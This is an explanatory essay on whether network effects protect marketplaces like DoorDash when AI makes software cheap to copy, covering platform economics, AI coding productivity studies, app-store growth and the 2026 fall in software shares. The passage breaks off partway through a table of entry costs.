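# Network effects, cheap AI-built software and the winner-take-all question

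## What are network effects, and why does cheap software raise the question?

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. With AI coding tools, a programmer can reproduce the parts of a food delivery app that a diner sees, such as the menus, the basket, the payment page and the map that tracks the courier. But the copy has no restaurants, couriers or diners, so nobody can get a meal from it. Investors and economists disagree about how much this protects the original app. They also disagree about whether the companies that build the most capable AI will end up controlling the valuable markets anyway.

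DoorDash, an American delivery company that started in 2013, needed years to fill its app. In September 2020 it had more than 390,000 restaurants and other merchants, 18 million consumers and 1 million couriers, according to *DoorDash IPO* (Motschwiller, 2020), an investor's summary of the company's stock market filing. DoorDash's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists over 56 million monthly users in December 2025 and over 9 million people who delivered at least one order that year. Some of the growth came from buying foreign rivals, and the company lost money in every year before 2024. According to secwatch.observer's *DoorDash Q3 revenue rises 34% to $4.6B; agrees to buy Instacart* (2026), DoorDash handled 993 million orders in the third quarter of 2026 and has agreed to pay about $17 billion for Instacart, a grocery delivery company. Nobody would pay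 that much for an app's code, but the price also covers contracts with grocers, a brand and much else, so the deal is weak evidence about network effects.

### The vocabulary

The simplest kind is the direct network effect, in which users benefit from having more users like themselves. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, uses the telephone as an example. Each new subscriber gives existing subscribers one more person to call and makes a phone more attractive to people without one.

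Delivery apps depend on a slightly different kind of network effect, called a cross-side network effect, in which users on one side of a platform gain from more users on the other. Diners gain from more restaurants, and restaurants gain from more diners. Diners gain nothing directly from other diners, and at busy times they would prefer fewer of them because they are all waiting for the same couriers.

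A multi-sided marketplace is a business that brings two or more groups together to trade and charges at least one of them. A flea market organiser, for example, rents tables to sellers and lets shoppers in free. DoorDash has three sides. It charges merchants a commission and diners fees, and it pays couriers. Economists use the related term "two-sided market" more broadly, to include platforms that don't look like marketplaces. *The Economics of Two-Sided Markets* (Rysman, 2009) gives the example of Sony's PlayStation, a console that neither players nor developers have any interest in without the other group.

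This mutual dependence makes a platform hard to start. Critical mass is the level of participation above which a platform grows by itself and below which it shrinks. A flea market with fifty tables draws a crowd, which attracts more sellers. If it has only five, shoppers leave early and some sellers don't return the next week. Anyone who opens a new market therefore faces the cold-start problem, the difficulty of attracting the first users to a platform that is worth little without them. DoorDash addressed this in part by listing restaurants that had never signed up, letting them see the extra orders, and then asking them for a contract. Motschwiller noted that the practice had drawn the attention of regulators in many states by 2020.

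Tipping is a market's move from several competing platforms to one. Expectations are a major cause. Klemperer explains that when people want to join the network everyone else will use, the one that looks like the winner attracts users for that reason, and so it wins. The QWERTY keyboard is the classic example. Typists learned the layout that most machines had, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep building it, and rival layouts never caught on. Some economists contest the details of this story. A smaller group doubts that network effects matter much in general, which Klemperer calls probably a minority view.

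How firmly a platform holds its users depends a good deal on multi-homing, which means using several competing platforms at once, as drivers do when they work for two ride-hailing apps. It also depends on switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in moving from one supplier to another. Someone changing banks, for example, has to fill in forms and redirect payments. Delivery platforms seem to have a weak hold on their users on both counts. DoorDash warns investors in its annual report that switching is "relatively easy" in its industry, and that diners, couriers and merchants may each use more than one platform. Companies write these warnings to cover whatever might go wrong, so this one probably overstates the risk, but it is still evidence against the view that DoorDash's users cannot leave.

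The fear behind the dispute is commoditisation, in which rival products become so alike and so cheap to make that no company can charge much above cost. When the patent on a painkiller runs out, several manufacturers sell the same tablet, and the price drops towards the cost of making it. If AI does the same to software, a company whose only asset is its program has a problem, though a company that also has a network may not.

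### What is not a network effect

Advantages that come from other sources are easy to mistake for network effects, and the mistake matters because AI threatens some of these advantages more than others.

The most understandable mistake is to confuse network effects with economies of scale. A seller has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as its volume rises. A big bakery can sell a cheaper loaf than a small one, but its customers benefit each other only through the price. Delivery combines the two effects. A courier who carries two orders down the same street costs less per order than one who crosses town for each, and Stanford Graduate School of Business' *DoorDash*, a teaching case on the company's first years, describes an operating model built around such route density. Denser routes also make delivery faster, which attracts more diners, who in turn attract more restaurants.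 Scale and the network therefore reinforce each other, and an outsider will struggle to tell how much of DoorDash's position comes from either.

Brand habit is also different from a network effect, because someone who opens the same app every Friday just because it is on their home screen isn't doing so because other people use it. Citrini Research, which published a much-discussed scenario of an AI-driven economic slump in February 2026, said delivery apps rely on this kind of habit. Fortune (2026) reported its phrase for them, "habitual intermediation", which roughly means collecting a fee from customers who have stopped comparing alternatives. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as finding and ordering a meal, need not have such habits. If DoorDash depends mostly on habit, agents could seriously damage its business without weakening its network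 effects.

Data lock-in is the third candidate. A firm with ten years of sales records in one supplier's database may stay with that supplier even if no other firm uses it, so data lock-in is a switching cost. AI may well lower it, because an agent can do much of the tedious work of moving records between systems. But exporting a diner's order history to a new platform does not bring the restaurants along.

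Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish network effects from switching costs and brand loyalty by which buyers the seller gains power over. Switching costs and brand loyalty give a seller power over buyers who have already chosen it, while network effects give it power over other buyers. A rival can win over diners who are merely used to DoorDash one at a time. But a diner who uses DoorDash for its restaurants has no reason to switch alone, however good the rival app is.

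### The argument that platforms keep their advantage

With the terms in place, the case for the platforms is short:

1. AI makes code cheap to write.
2. A platform's value lies mainly in the people and businesses that take part in it.
3. Participation stays costly to assemble, even when code does not.
4. So established platforms keep their advantage over newcomers who copy their software.

This argument comes mainly from investors. *Good news* (Immerman and Rodriguez, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, defends a broad version that covers business software as well as marketplaces. The firm invests in software companies, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion. *Why network effects, taste, and rails are the new software moats*, by Liu, an adviser to several investment firms, also counts network effects among the advantages that survive AI coding tools. ("Moat" is investors'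 slang for whatever keeps competitors out.)

Immerman and Rodriguez were writing in March 2026, after funds that hold listed software companies had fallen by 30 percent since the start of the year. Their central argument is that the value of these companies never lay in their code. If it had, free open-source programs or cheap engineers in poorer countries would have put the big software companies out of business long ago. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a software company is simply its code, but it is less reassuring about AI. Open-source programs still need someone to install, adapt and maintain them, which is why many customers paid a supplier. An AI system that also does this work removes a barrier that earlier cheap code did not.

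They then assess seven business advantages listed by the strategy writer Hamilton Helmer. Switching costs are the only one they expect to weaken, since agents can handle much of the migration from one supplier to another. They think scale was never decisive in software but may become more important, because heavy users of AI computing will pay less per unit. Brand could also matter more if unknown sellers flood the market, though they acknowledge that purchasing agents might choose on price alone. They expect data that rivals cannot easily obtain to become more valuable as AI becomes able to do more with it. They also see room for newcomers whose pricing an older company cannot match without hurting its own sales, such as a customer service firm that charges per conversation where its established rival charges per employee using the software.

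Immerman and Rodriguez go further than most and predict that AI will strengthen network effects, because users will be able to do more with any given network. They support this with examples but no measurements. Their main example, the sales software company Salesforce, is mixed. Outside developers write add-ons for Salesforce because so many firms use it, and firms use it partly for the add-ons, which is a cross-side network effect. But a firm with all its customer records in Salesforce also stays because leaving is a nuisance, and Immerman and Rodriguez expect AI to erode that advantage. They also rank detailed knowledge of how a client organisation works, built into the software over years, above network effects, as "perhaps" the strongest advantage. Their essay makes only part of the case that marketplaces in particular are defensible.

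The paper concedes that some software companies will lose, including those whose products do little more than make common functions slightly more convenient, and those that own old record-keeping systems and raise prices every year.

Citrini's scenario directly contradicts the claim that participation stays costly. In the passages Asianet Newsable quoted, a "competent developer" could launch a working rival to DoorDash within weeks, and many developers do. The new platforms pass 90 to 95 percent of the delivery fee to the driver. Drivers track jobs from twenty or thirty platforms on one screen, and diners' AI agents compare all the apps and the restaurant's own website before every order. Multi-homing, or using several platforms at once, becomes nearly free for everyone, and margins shrink to almost nothing.

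This scenario describes what could happen and is not evidence that it is happening. But it does identify the first argument's most vulnerable premise. Cheap code alone leaves the newcomer's app empty, but the app might not stay empty if agents can check thirty apps as easily as one, restaurants are willing to take orders from thirty services, and someone handles complaints when orders go wrong.

### The argument that one AI company may end up dominant

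The competing argument starts with the AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind:

1. AI capability compounds, because better AI systems help to build still better ones.
2. The leader's gap over its rivals therefore widens.
3. A company can turn superior capability into control of other markets.
4. So one firm may end up dominant across much of the economy.

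The usual mechanism behind the opening premise is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. The gap in ability between the leader and its followers can widen even if the followers stay the same amount of time behind. If a rival always needs six months to match the leader's current abilities, those six months represent a larger and larger difference in ability as progress speeds up.

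This doesn't directly contradict the case for the platforms, which concerns a programmer who has only copied code. An AI lab would have a great deal of money, many users of its own and perhaps the agents that place the orders, so someone could accept that DoorDash is safe from the programmer and still expect it to lose to the lab.

The fullest statement of this view is a forum post from August 2026, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*. It considers whether a single company or government could become so powerful that no coalition of rivals could restrain it. An actor reaches "escape velocity" if it gains power faster than the others can notice the threat, agree on a response and carry it out. As an early sign, the post cites Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. Revenue measures what customers pay,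 so this growth doesn't show that Anthropic's lead in capability is widening. In the discussion under the post, the author conceded that OpenAI might be catching up.

The author does not treat dominance as settled. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany expanded quickly but failed once their enemies had time to unite, and a ten-year transition to very powerful AI would give AI companies' rivals time to do the same. The author sees price cuts by Meta, and an alliance of large AI companies around openly released models, as possible first moves of this kind against Anthropic.

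The post responded to a public quarrel about who believes in the one-company outcome, the boldest version of the argument. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that several people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, pointed out that Amodei had not personally addressed the claim.

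Amodei made a more modest claim. He wrote that he believes AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, which he regards as very different from a future with only one or a few companies. His reason also differs from the forum post's. In Kahn's account, Amodei pointed to the computing power that companies need to train powerful models and serve them to customers. That is closer to an argument from economies of scale than from recursive self-improvement, and an industry with large fixed costs can still support several big firms, as aircraft manufacturing has. Amodei added that openly released models would solve only part of the problem, since they also need computing power to train and run.

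## How much cheaper has AI made software, and what has that done to software companies?

Both arguments assume that AI has made software much cheaper to produce. It has made code cheaper. In measurements up to spring 2026, though, programmers with AI tools wrote many times more code but released only about a third more software, and most of the new apps had few users.

### How much faster do programmers work?

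Nearly all programmers now use AI coding tools. Dubach reports that DX, which measures the work of software teams, surveyed 121,000 programmers at more than 450 companies and found that 92.6 percent used AI for coding at least once a month. How much they gain from it is harder to establish.

For a while the best-known result was that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked through 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

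That result is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten people who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people who benefit most from AI had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did join held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part.

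The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), counts what programmers produce instead of timing them. It uses data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and covers three generations of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that edit code while the programmer watches; and agents that work through a task alone. It compares each programmer who took up a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year could have been using AI without leaving a trace. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations.

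| What the programmer produces | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The figure for releases leaves out the agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves.

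Demirer and colleagues put the shrinkage down to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide when the product is ready. Their model treats each row of the table as a stage that combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete results, and with their estimates it comes to

G(next) = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

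Here G is the factor by which one stage's output has grown, and G(next) is the growth at the following stage if people there put in no more effort than before. If code became free and unlimited, the first term would vanish, and the next stage would produce 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.6, times as much as before. Repeating the calculation for the remaining four stages gives a rise in releases of only about 9 percent. The economists call the model highly stylised, and it describes tools that only write code. Agents also help with the later stages, and they raised output there by more than the formula predicts. Those stages therefore limit releases less than the model implies, and better agents could reduce the limit further.

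People may take up a new tool just as they begin a busy stretch, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. To check for this, the economists applied the same method to Docker, a popular software-packaging tool unrelated to AI. Commits settled about 23 percent higher among new Docker users, compared with 109 percent for AI agents that work alongside the programmer, so busy stretches can explain only a small part of the increase. The result for releases is less certain. Most programmers had published nothing in the weeks before they took up a tool, so they dropped out of that calculation. Among the agents, only Anthropic's Claude Code had a clear effect on releases, an increase of about 29 percent. The effects of GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

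Results from inside a large company fall in a similar range. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the first full week of January 2026. The researchers used the records of colleagues who used neither tool to estimate what these engineers would have produced without them. Over almost four months, the adopters completed 24 percent more pull requests than expected, with an uncertainty range of about 15 to 34 percent. The researchers also ran the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025 and found no effect, which supports the method. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24 percent is only the gain from adding agents. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools, and they acknowledge that counting pull requests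 favors people who make many small changes.

Programmers themselves report much bigger gains. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Some of the difference probably comes from tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher may spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that the project didn't really need. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in 2025.

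Studies measure AI's effect on productivity in so many ways that their results are bound to differ. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a study typically uses five. They conclude that AI can help but that no simple figure holds across settings.

A gain in speed also doesn't reduce costs by the same percentage. If an engineer on an unchanged salary completes 24 percent more pull requests, the labour cost of each one falls by about 19 percent, and the employer then has to pay for the AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report about a Meta employee whose AI use in 30 days could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. That is an extreme case, but they say a large organisation can easily spend millions of dollars a year on AI.

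These studies probably understate how much cheaper software has become by December 2026. The gains in the GitHub data grew as new models came out, and the measurements stop in the spring. The studies also cover people who could already program. In *What is Software Worth when Everyone Writes Software?*, the venture investor chudson describes building about two dozen AI agents for everyday work without ever having properly learned a programming language. People like chudson would otherwise have had to hire a programmer or go without, so they save far more than 19 percent.

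Copying software may also cost less than the average software project, because the original company has already made many of the decisions that slow programmers down, such as whether diners want a map in a delivery app.

### More apps, but few new users

If software is cheaper to make, more people should be offering it, and they are. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024. The number then rose by 30 percent in 2025, to nearly 600,000. In the first half of 2026 it doubled to about 560,000 (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). If the second half of the year matches the first, the 2026 total will be well above the 2016 total, which these percentages imply was just under 900,000.

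A separate count, Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), reports 448,000 new apps in 2024 and 557,000 in 2025. Appfigures credits AI coding tools for the increase, but also points out that new apps had begun to find an audience through TikTok and Instagram, which would have attracted more developers even without those tools.

App downloads rose by only 3 percent in 2025, according to TechSpot (2026). *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that downloads rose by 2 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number of new apps doubled. The download figures cover old apps as well as new ones, so they can't show by themselves that the new apps failed.

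Demirer and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They looked at how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch, in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading mostly free software. Total use of new apps did not increase in any of the four. The share that failed to reach even a modest audience went up, which suggests that the additional apps were not each serving a small group unusually well. Either many of them are poor, or people need more time to discover them. The economists say they cannot determine which from their data.

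This is some indirect support for the claim that attracting users stays expensive after code becomes cheap. It is only indirect because few of these apps are marketplaces and most of their makers had little money to spend on attracting anyone. The counts also miss much of the software that companies buy, which is sold outside app stores, and the tools that people build for their own use. chudson thinks this personal software is growing quickly. It could take business away from software companies without producing any app-store downloads.

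### The costs that remain

A software company does a lot besides writing code, and AI has not made all of it cheaper. Customer support probably is cheaper, since Demirer and colleagues list it among the kinds of work in which studies mostly find gains of 15 to 50 percent from AI. They also list law, so compliance paperwork may be getting cheaper too. But a hospital buying patient-record software wants a supplier that will sign a contract and take responsibility for a breach, and faster drafting does little to help a new company that customers don't yet trust.

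AI agents can do some software maintenance, but they also produce a growing mass of code that few people understand. chudson describes people who build their own replacement for a customer relationship management system, or CRM, the database in which a business records its customers and sales. They are delighted at first, but then something breaks, colleagues ask for new features, and the builder becomes the system's full-time developer. chudson expects businesses to keep paying suppliers for upkeep, though less than they used to.

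The effect on security is unclear. AI can both write code and look for flaws in it, but there is now much more code to check. TechSpot reports that Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, has warned that the flood of new apps could strain Apple's resources and let malware through.

Selling may even have become more expensive. When twice as many new apps compete for roughly the same number of downloads, getting each one noticed takes more work. This helps established companies, because customers have already heard of them.

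### Two ways to lose revenue

Cheap substitutes, whether sold by a newcomer or built by the customer, are the obvious threat to a software company. As chudson points out, buyers who merely believe they could build a simple tool themselves will resist paying much for it.

AI can also reduce a software company's revenue without a competitor taking its customers. Many software companies charge per seat, meaning a fee for each employee who uses the product. Suppose a business has 200 customer service staff and pays $100 a month for each of them, or $240,000 a year. If AI lets it manage with 120 staff, its bill drops 40 percent, to $144,000, even though it is still happy with the software.

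A product can be safe from one of these threats and badly exposed to the other. Baillie Gifford's *Is AI eating software?* (2026) argues that companies will keep their systems of record, the authoritative databases for things like payroll or sales, because AI agents need reliable data even if they never open the program's screens. The argument is plausible, though it suits Baillie Gifford, an investment firm with holdings in suppliers of such systems as well as in Anthropic. But an agent that never opens the screens may not need a seat either, so a supplier that charges by the seat could keep its customers while its income shrinks.

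The usual remedy is to charge for use, for example per transaction or per task completed. Baillie Gifford expects companies to move gradually to this kind of pricing. It thinks the products most at risk are simple ones sold by the seat, without their own data or high switching costs. Changing to usage-based pricing is also risky for the supplier, because customers will stop paying for seats that hardly anyone uses.

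Marketplaces mostly avoid this second threat. DoorDash takes a commission on orders, so its revenue doesn't depend on how many people a restaurant employs. Part of what frightened software investors in 2026 therefore has little to do with network effects and would not apply even to a marketplace with a weak network.

### The fall in software shares

*The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, reports that by August 2026 fear of AI had cut the value of software companies by about $2 trillion in a year. ("SaaS" stands for software as a service, which customers rent over the internet.) It argues that investors panicked, and its main example is Salesforce.

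Salesforce is a good test because it faces both threats. Its CRM is the product people most often talk about rebuilding with AI, and the company has long charged by the seat. By late August its shares had fallen about 20 percent since the start of the year and 40 percent from their peak. But Salesforce announced record results for the quarter that ended in January 2026, and annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of launch.

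Henriques takes the growth of Agentforce as a sign that Salesforce will gain from AI. On this view, AI models are becoming interchangeable while years of customer records gain in value. The growth is impressive, but Agentforce is still a small part of a company that had revenue of almost $38 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Agentforce's growth also doesn't show whether customers are paying for fewer seats. If a customer spends an extra $1 million on agents and then cancels $1 million of licences for staff it no longer needs, Agentforce grows but Salesforce's total revenue stays the same. Total revenue and the number of paid seats over the next few years will be better evidence than Agentforce sales.

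Good results today don't prove that the investors were wrong, either. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. To investors who want a 10 percent return, a company that earns $100 a year is worth $1,000 if they expect the profits to last for ever. If they come to believe that the profits will stop after ten years, it is worth about $614. Its value has dropped by 39 percent, close to the fall in Salesforce's shares from their peak, even though nothing has yet gone wrong with the business. Share prices also move with interest rates and fashion, and a share that was too expensive can fall a long way for that reason alone. The sell-off therefore shows that investors became more worried about AI, but it is poor evidence of how much damage AI will do.

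Shares in some marketplaces also fell, which worries about copied code and lost seats don't explain. Henriques names Booking Holdings, which connects travellers with hotels, among the companies that investors punished unfairly, and DoorDash's shares fell after Citrini published its scenario in February. Two companies are too few to show whether marketplaces as a group held up better than software firms that charge by the seat. A fair comparison would follow both groups over the same months and allow for how expensive their shares were at the start. But the two falls suggest that investors saw a danger to marketplaces unrelated to seats, such as the ordering agents in Citrini's scenario.

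## Why does copying a marketplace's software not copy the marketplace?

The developer in Citrini's scenario could probably build a rival to DoorDash within weeks, but the app would launch without restaurants, couriers or customers. Recruiting them costs money, probably far more than building the software if the newcomer wants to operate in many cities.

### Expectations can shut out an equal product

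Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, with telephones and computers in mind. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes firms that sell the same product with a network effect. Buyers have to choose a firm before they know how many others will choose it, so they go by what they expect. An outcome is an equilibrium only if those expectations turn out to be right.

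But several outcomes can pass this test. In an invented example, two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make. The keenest customer would pay $10 for the product even if nobody else had it. That amount falls by $1 for every thousand customers, ranked from most to least keen, and eventually drops below zero because some people would want the product only for its network. Everyone also values the network at $11 if 7,000 people use the same firm's product, and at $14 if 12,000 do.

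If buyers expect the firms to split the market, each firm sells to 7,000 people at $7. If buyers expect everyone to choose the first firm, it sells to 12,000 people at $12. The second firm then has no network, and without one the next customer values its product at minus $2, so the firm would have to pay people to take a product exactly as good as its rival's.

A perfect copy of DoorDash's app could fail for the same reason, but we can't tell from Katz and Shapiro's theory whether it would. They don't model how people form their expectations, and their theory allows both the equal split and the monopoly. An established company has an advantage because anyone can see that it already has users, though a newcomer with a famous name or a rich backer might change people's minds.

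The problem disappears if the newcomer's product works with the leader's network. When all the products are compatible, the model has only one equilibrium, in which identical firms share the market equally. A new phone company can sell to its first customer because that customer can call other companies' customers. Firms with large networks or good reputations therefore tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, and small firms tend to favour it. A small firm can sometimes achieve compatibility without the leader's consent by building an adapter. Katz and Shapiro mention a program from the 1960s that let Honeywell's mainframes run software written for IBM's. The equivalent in food delivery would be an app that could order from DoorDash's restaurants on DoorDash's terms. AI agents might attempt this, and DoorDash might try to block them.

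### How critical mass works

A marketplace has to attract two groups, each of which is waiting for the other. Economists call this the chicken-and-egg problem. A small model shows how the waiting can end in success or failure. Suppose that the diners and the restaurants in a city behave alike, and that each of them joins a new platform if

b·n − c ≥ θ

Here n is the share of the other side that is on the platform, b is the value of having all of them there, and c is the burden of joining, including any fee. θ is a person's own reluctance to join, such as a dislike of learning new apps. It is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, so the share of people who want to join is b·n − c, as long as the result lies between 0 and 1.

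If b is 3, c is 0.5 and the platform starts with 30 percent of each side, the share that wants to be on it is 3 × 0.30 − 0.5, or 40 percent, so more people join. Once 40 percent are there, 70 percent want to be on it, and after that everybody does. If the platform starts with 20 percent, only 10 percent want to be on it, so half of the users leave, and then the rest do.

The dividing line is the share at which nobody wants to join or leave, where n = b·n − c. Solving for n gives c/(b − 1), which is 25 percent. A platform with exactly 25 percent of each side would stay there, but a slight gain would lead to further growth and a slight loss to further decline. *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms* (ten Kate and Niels, 2024) defines critical mass as this unstable equilibrium and traces the term to the design of the atomic bomb, where it meant the amount of uranium needed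 for a chain reaction.

They also work out when such a point exists. An increase on one side must lead to a larger increase on that same side once the other side has responded. In the example, if the number of restaurants rises by 1 percent from the critical level, the number of diners who want to join rises by 3 percent, which in turn raises the number of restaurants by 9 percent. Growth continues because this 9 percent rise is larger than the 1 percent rise that started it. One side can respond weakly if the other responds strongly enough to make up for it, but each side must attract the other. Advertisers want more viewers, but viewers rarely want more adverts, so in ten Kate and Niels's model a television channel paid for by advertising has no critical mass.

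Real platforms rarely start with equal shares of both sides. Suppose a newcomer has 40 percent of the restaurants but only 20 percent of the diners. That many restaurants would attract 70 percent of the diners, but that few diners would keep only 10 percent of the restaurants. The platform fills up if the diners join before the restaurants leave, and empties if the restaurants leave first. *Failure to Launch* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2010) treats critical mass as a frontier of such combinations and concludes, under fairly weak assumptions, that a platform needs enough members of both groups to get going. Ten Kate and Niels accept the idea of a frontier but point out that nobody can draw it without knowing how quickly each side reacts.

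A founder knows even less than that. The 25 percent threshold in the example follows from its assumed numbers. According to ten Kate and Niels, a real company learns how people react to its prices and size only near the levels it has reached so far, and typically cannot tell whether a threshold lies ahead. It may spend for years on a platform that would shrink at any price high enough to cover its costs.

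Copying DoorDash's software does not raise n, which starts at zero. A pleasant app might lower c a little, and an AI agent that signs people up and compares apps for them might lower it a lot. In the model, a platform can only end up full or empty, which is an exaggeration. A small service can survive in one neighbourhood, or among people who care about something the big apps neglect, and two platforms can share a city for years.

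### Why one side pays less

A newcomer can recruit people until it passes the threshold, or it can lower the threshold. If joining bonuses lower c from 0.5 to 0.2, critical mass falls from 25 percent to 10 percent. The platform that was shrinking with 20 percent of each side now grows to 40 percent and then to 100. Once it is full, the company can withdraw the bonuses and nobody leaves, because a full platform is worth joining even at the old cost.

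The company doesn't have to pay both sides. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2014, reprint of a 2003 paper) shows that how a platform splits its charges between the two sides can matter as much as the total. Its main example is payment cards, but the same reasoning applies to a marketplace for meals.

Suppose a platform needs $8 from each order and can charge the diner, the restaurant or both. Every diner and restaurant would use it for free, but each dollar charged to diners drives away an eighth of them, and each dollar charged to restaurants drives away a sixteenth of them. The number of orders is proportional to the share of diners who stay multiplied by the share of restaurants who stay. If each side pays $4, half of the diners and three quarters of the restaurants stay, and the platform handles 37.5 percent of the possible orders. If restaurants pay the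 full $8, all of the diners and half of the restaurants stay, and it handles 50 percent. The platform earns the same amount per order but gets a third more orders.

At the best split, moving a dollar of the fee from one side to the other doesn't change the number of orders. In the example, charging diners $1 would drive away an eighth of them, and cutting the restaurants' fee by the same amount would bring in an eighth more restaurants. If restaurants were even less sensitive to fees, and a discount could attract still more diners, the best price for diners would be below zero.

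All this depends on the two sides being unable to undo the split. Evans (2011), in *Platform Economics*, a collection partly funded by Microsoft and Visa, contrasts platforms with the textbook wheat market, where a tax on buyers has the same effect as a tax on sellers because the price of wheat adjusts. Delivery falls between the two, because a restaurant can pass part of the commission back to the diner by raising its menu prices in the app.

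Which side pays less varies widely between platforms. Rochet and Tirole note that games console makers sold consoles cheaply to players and earned their money from game developers, while makers of computer operating systems helped developers and charged users. A group that the other side particularly wants to reach tends to pay less. American Express could charge shops more than Visa did because shops especially wanted its corporate cardholders as customers. The gap narrowed in the 1990s, as more of those cardholders also got a Visa or MasterCard and shops could more easily refuse American Express. A group that is already captive tends to pay more. When American banks launched debit cards for use in shops, most customers already had a suitable card for cash machines, so the banks kept fees low for shops, which still had to install keypads. Rochet and Tirole call these cases casual evidence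 and leave statistical tests to others.

Multi-homing also affects who pays. Belleflamme and Peitz quote Mark Armstrong's 2006 account of a market in which one side uses a single platform and the other uses several. If each diner has only one delivery app, a restaurant that wants to reach all of them has to be on every app, and each app can charge it heavily for access to its own diners. The apps must compete for diners, so they pass much of that money on to them through low or zero prices. In Armstrong and Wright's *Two-sided Markets, Competitive Bottlenecks and Exclusive Contracts*, sellers sign up with several platforms but end up with none of the gains from trade. Peitz's more recent *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (2025) also finds that each fee includes a discount for attracting users.

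A newcomer may therefore find restaurants fairly easy to sign up, since being on one more app costs them little, but diners are more expensive to attract.

An established platform's high charges to one side can also give a newcomer an opening. Caillaud and Jullien (2003), in *Chicken & Egg*, study competition between online matchmakers that can charge different people different prices. A newcomer can then "divide and conquer" by paying one side to come and charging the other side for access to it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thousand diners each gain $8 a month from the established app. A newcomer offers each of them $9 a month to use its app instead, which costs it $9,000 a month. Ten local restaurants each earn $1,500 a month from these diners and would together pay up to $15,000 a month to keep them. The newcomer can come out $6,000 a month ahead, even if everyone had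 expected it to fail.

The established company can prevent this by treating its diners better. If they gained $16 a month from its app, luring them away would cost more than the restaurants could pay. The threat of entry therefore limits how much the company can charge. Rochet and Tirole describe a related model of Jullien's in which this threat cuts the incumbent's profits so far that it may prefer to make its platform compatible with the newcomer's. Katz and Shapiro expect the opposite from a firm with a large network.

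Dividing and conquering works less well if diners take the $9 and keep using both apps. Restaurants can still reach them through the old app, so they have little reason to pay the new one. DoorDash warns investors that diners can easily use several apps. A rival can therefore attract DoorDash's diners easily but will find it hard to earn money from them.

### What a newcomer would have to spend

Software is a small part of the cost of entry, as a rough budget shows. The figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. In a city with 1,000,000 potential diners and 4,000 restaurants, a newcomer needs 25 percent of each to reach critical mass, as in the model. Attracting a diner costs $40 in vouchers and advertising. Signing a restaurant costs $5,000 in salespeople's time, equipment and months without commission. The newcomer therefore spends $10 million on 250,000 diners and $5 million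 on 1,000 restaurants, or $15 million in all. Entering fifty such cities costs $750 million.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of the software from $20 million to $0.2 million. The table compares the effect on a national marketplace, a marketplace in one city, and a software tool, such as an invoicing program, that has no network and needs $5 million of marketing.

| | Marketplace in 50 cities | Marketplace in one city | Plain software tool |
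|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or marketing | $750 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Total with the old software cost | $770 million | $35 million | $25 million |
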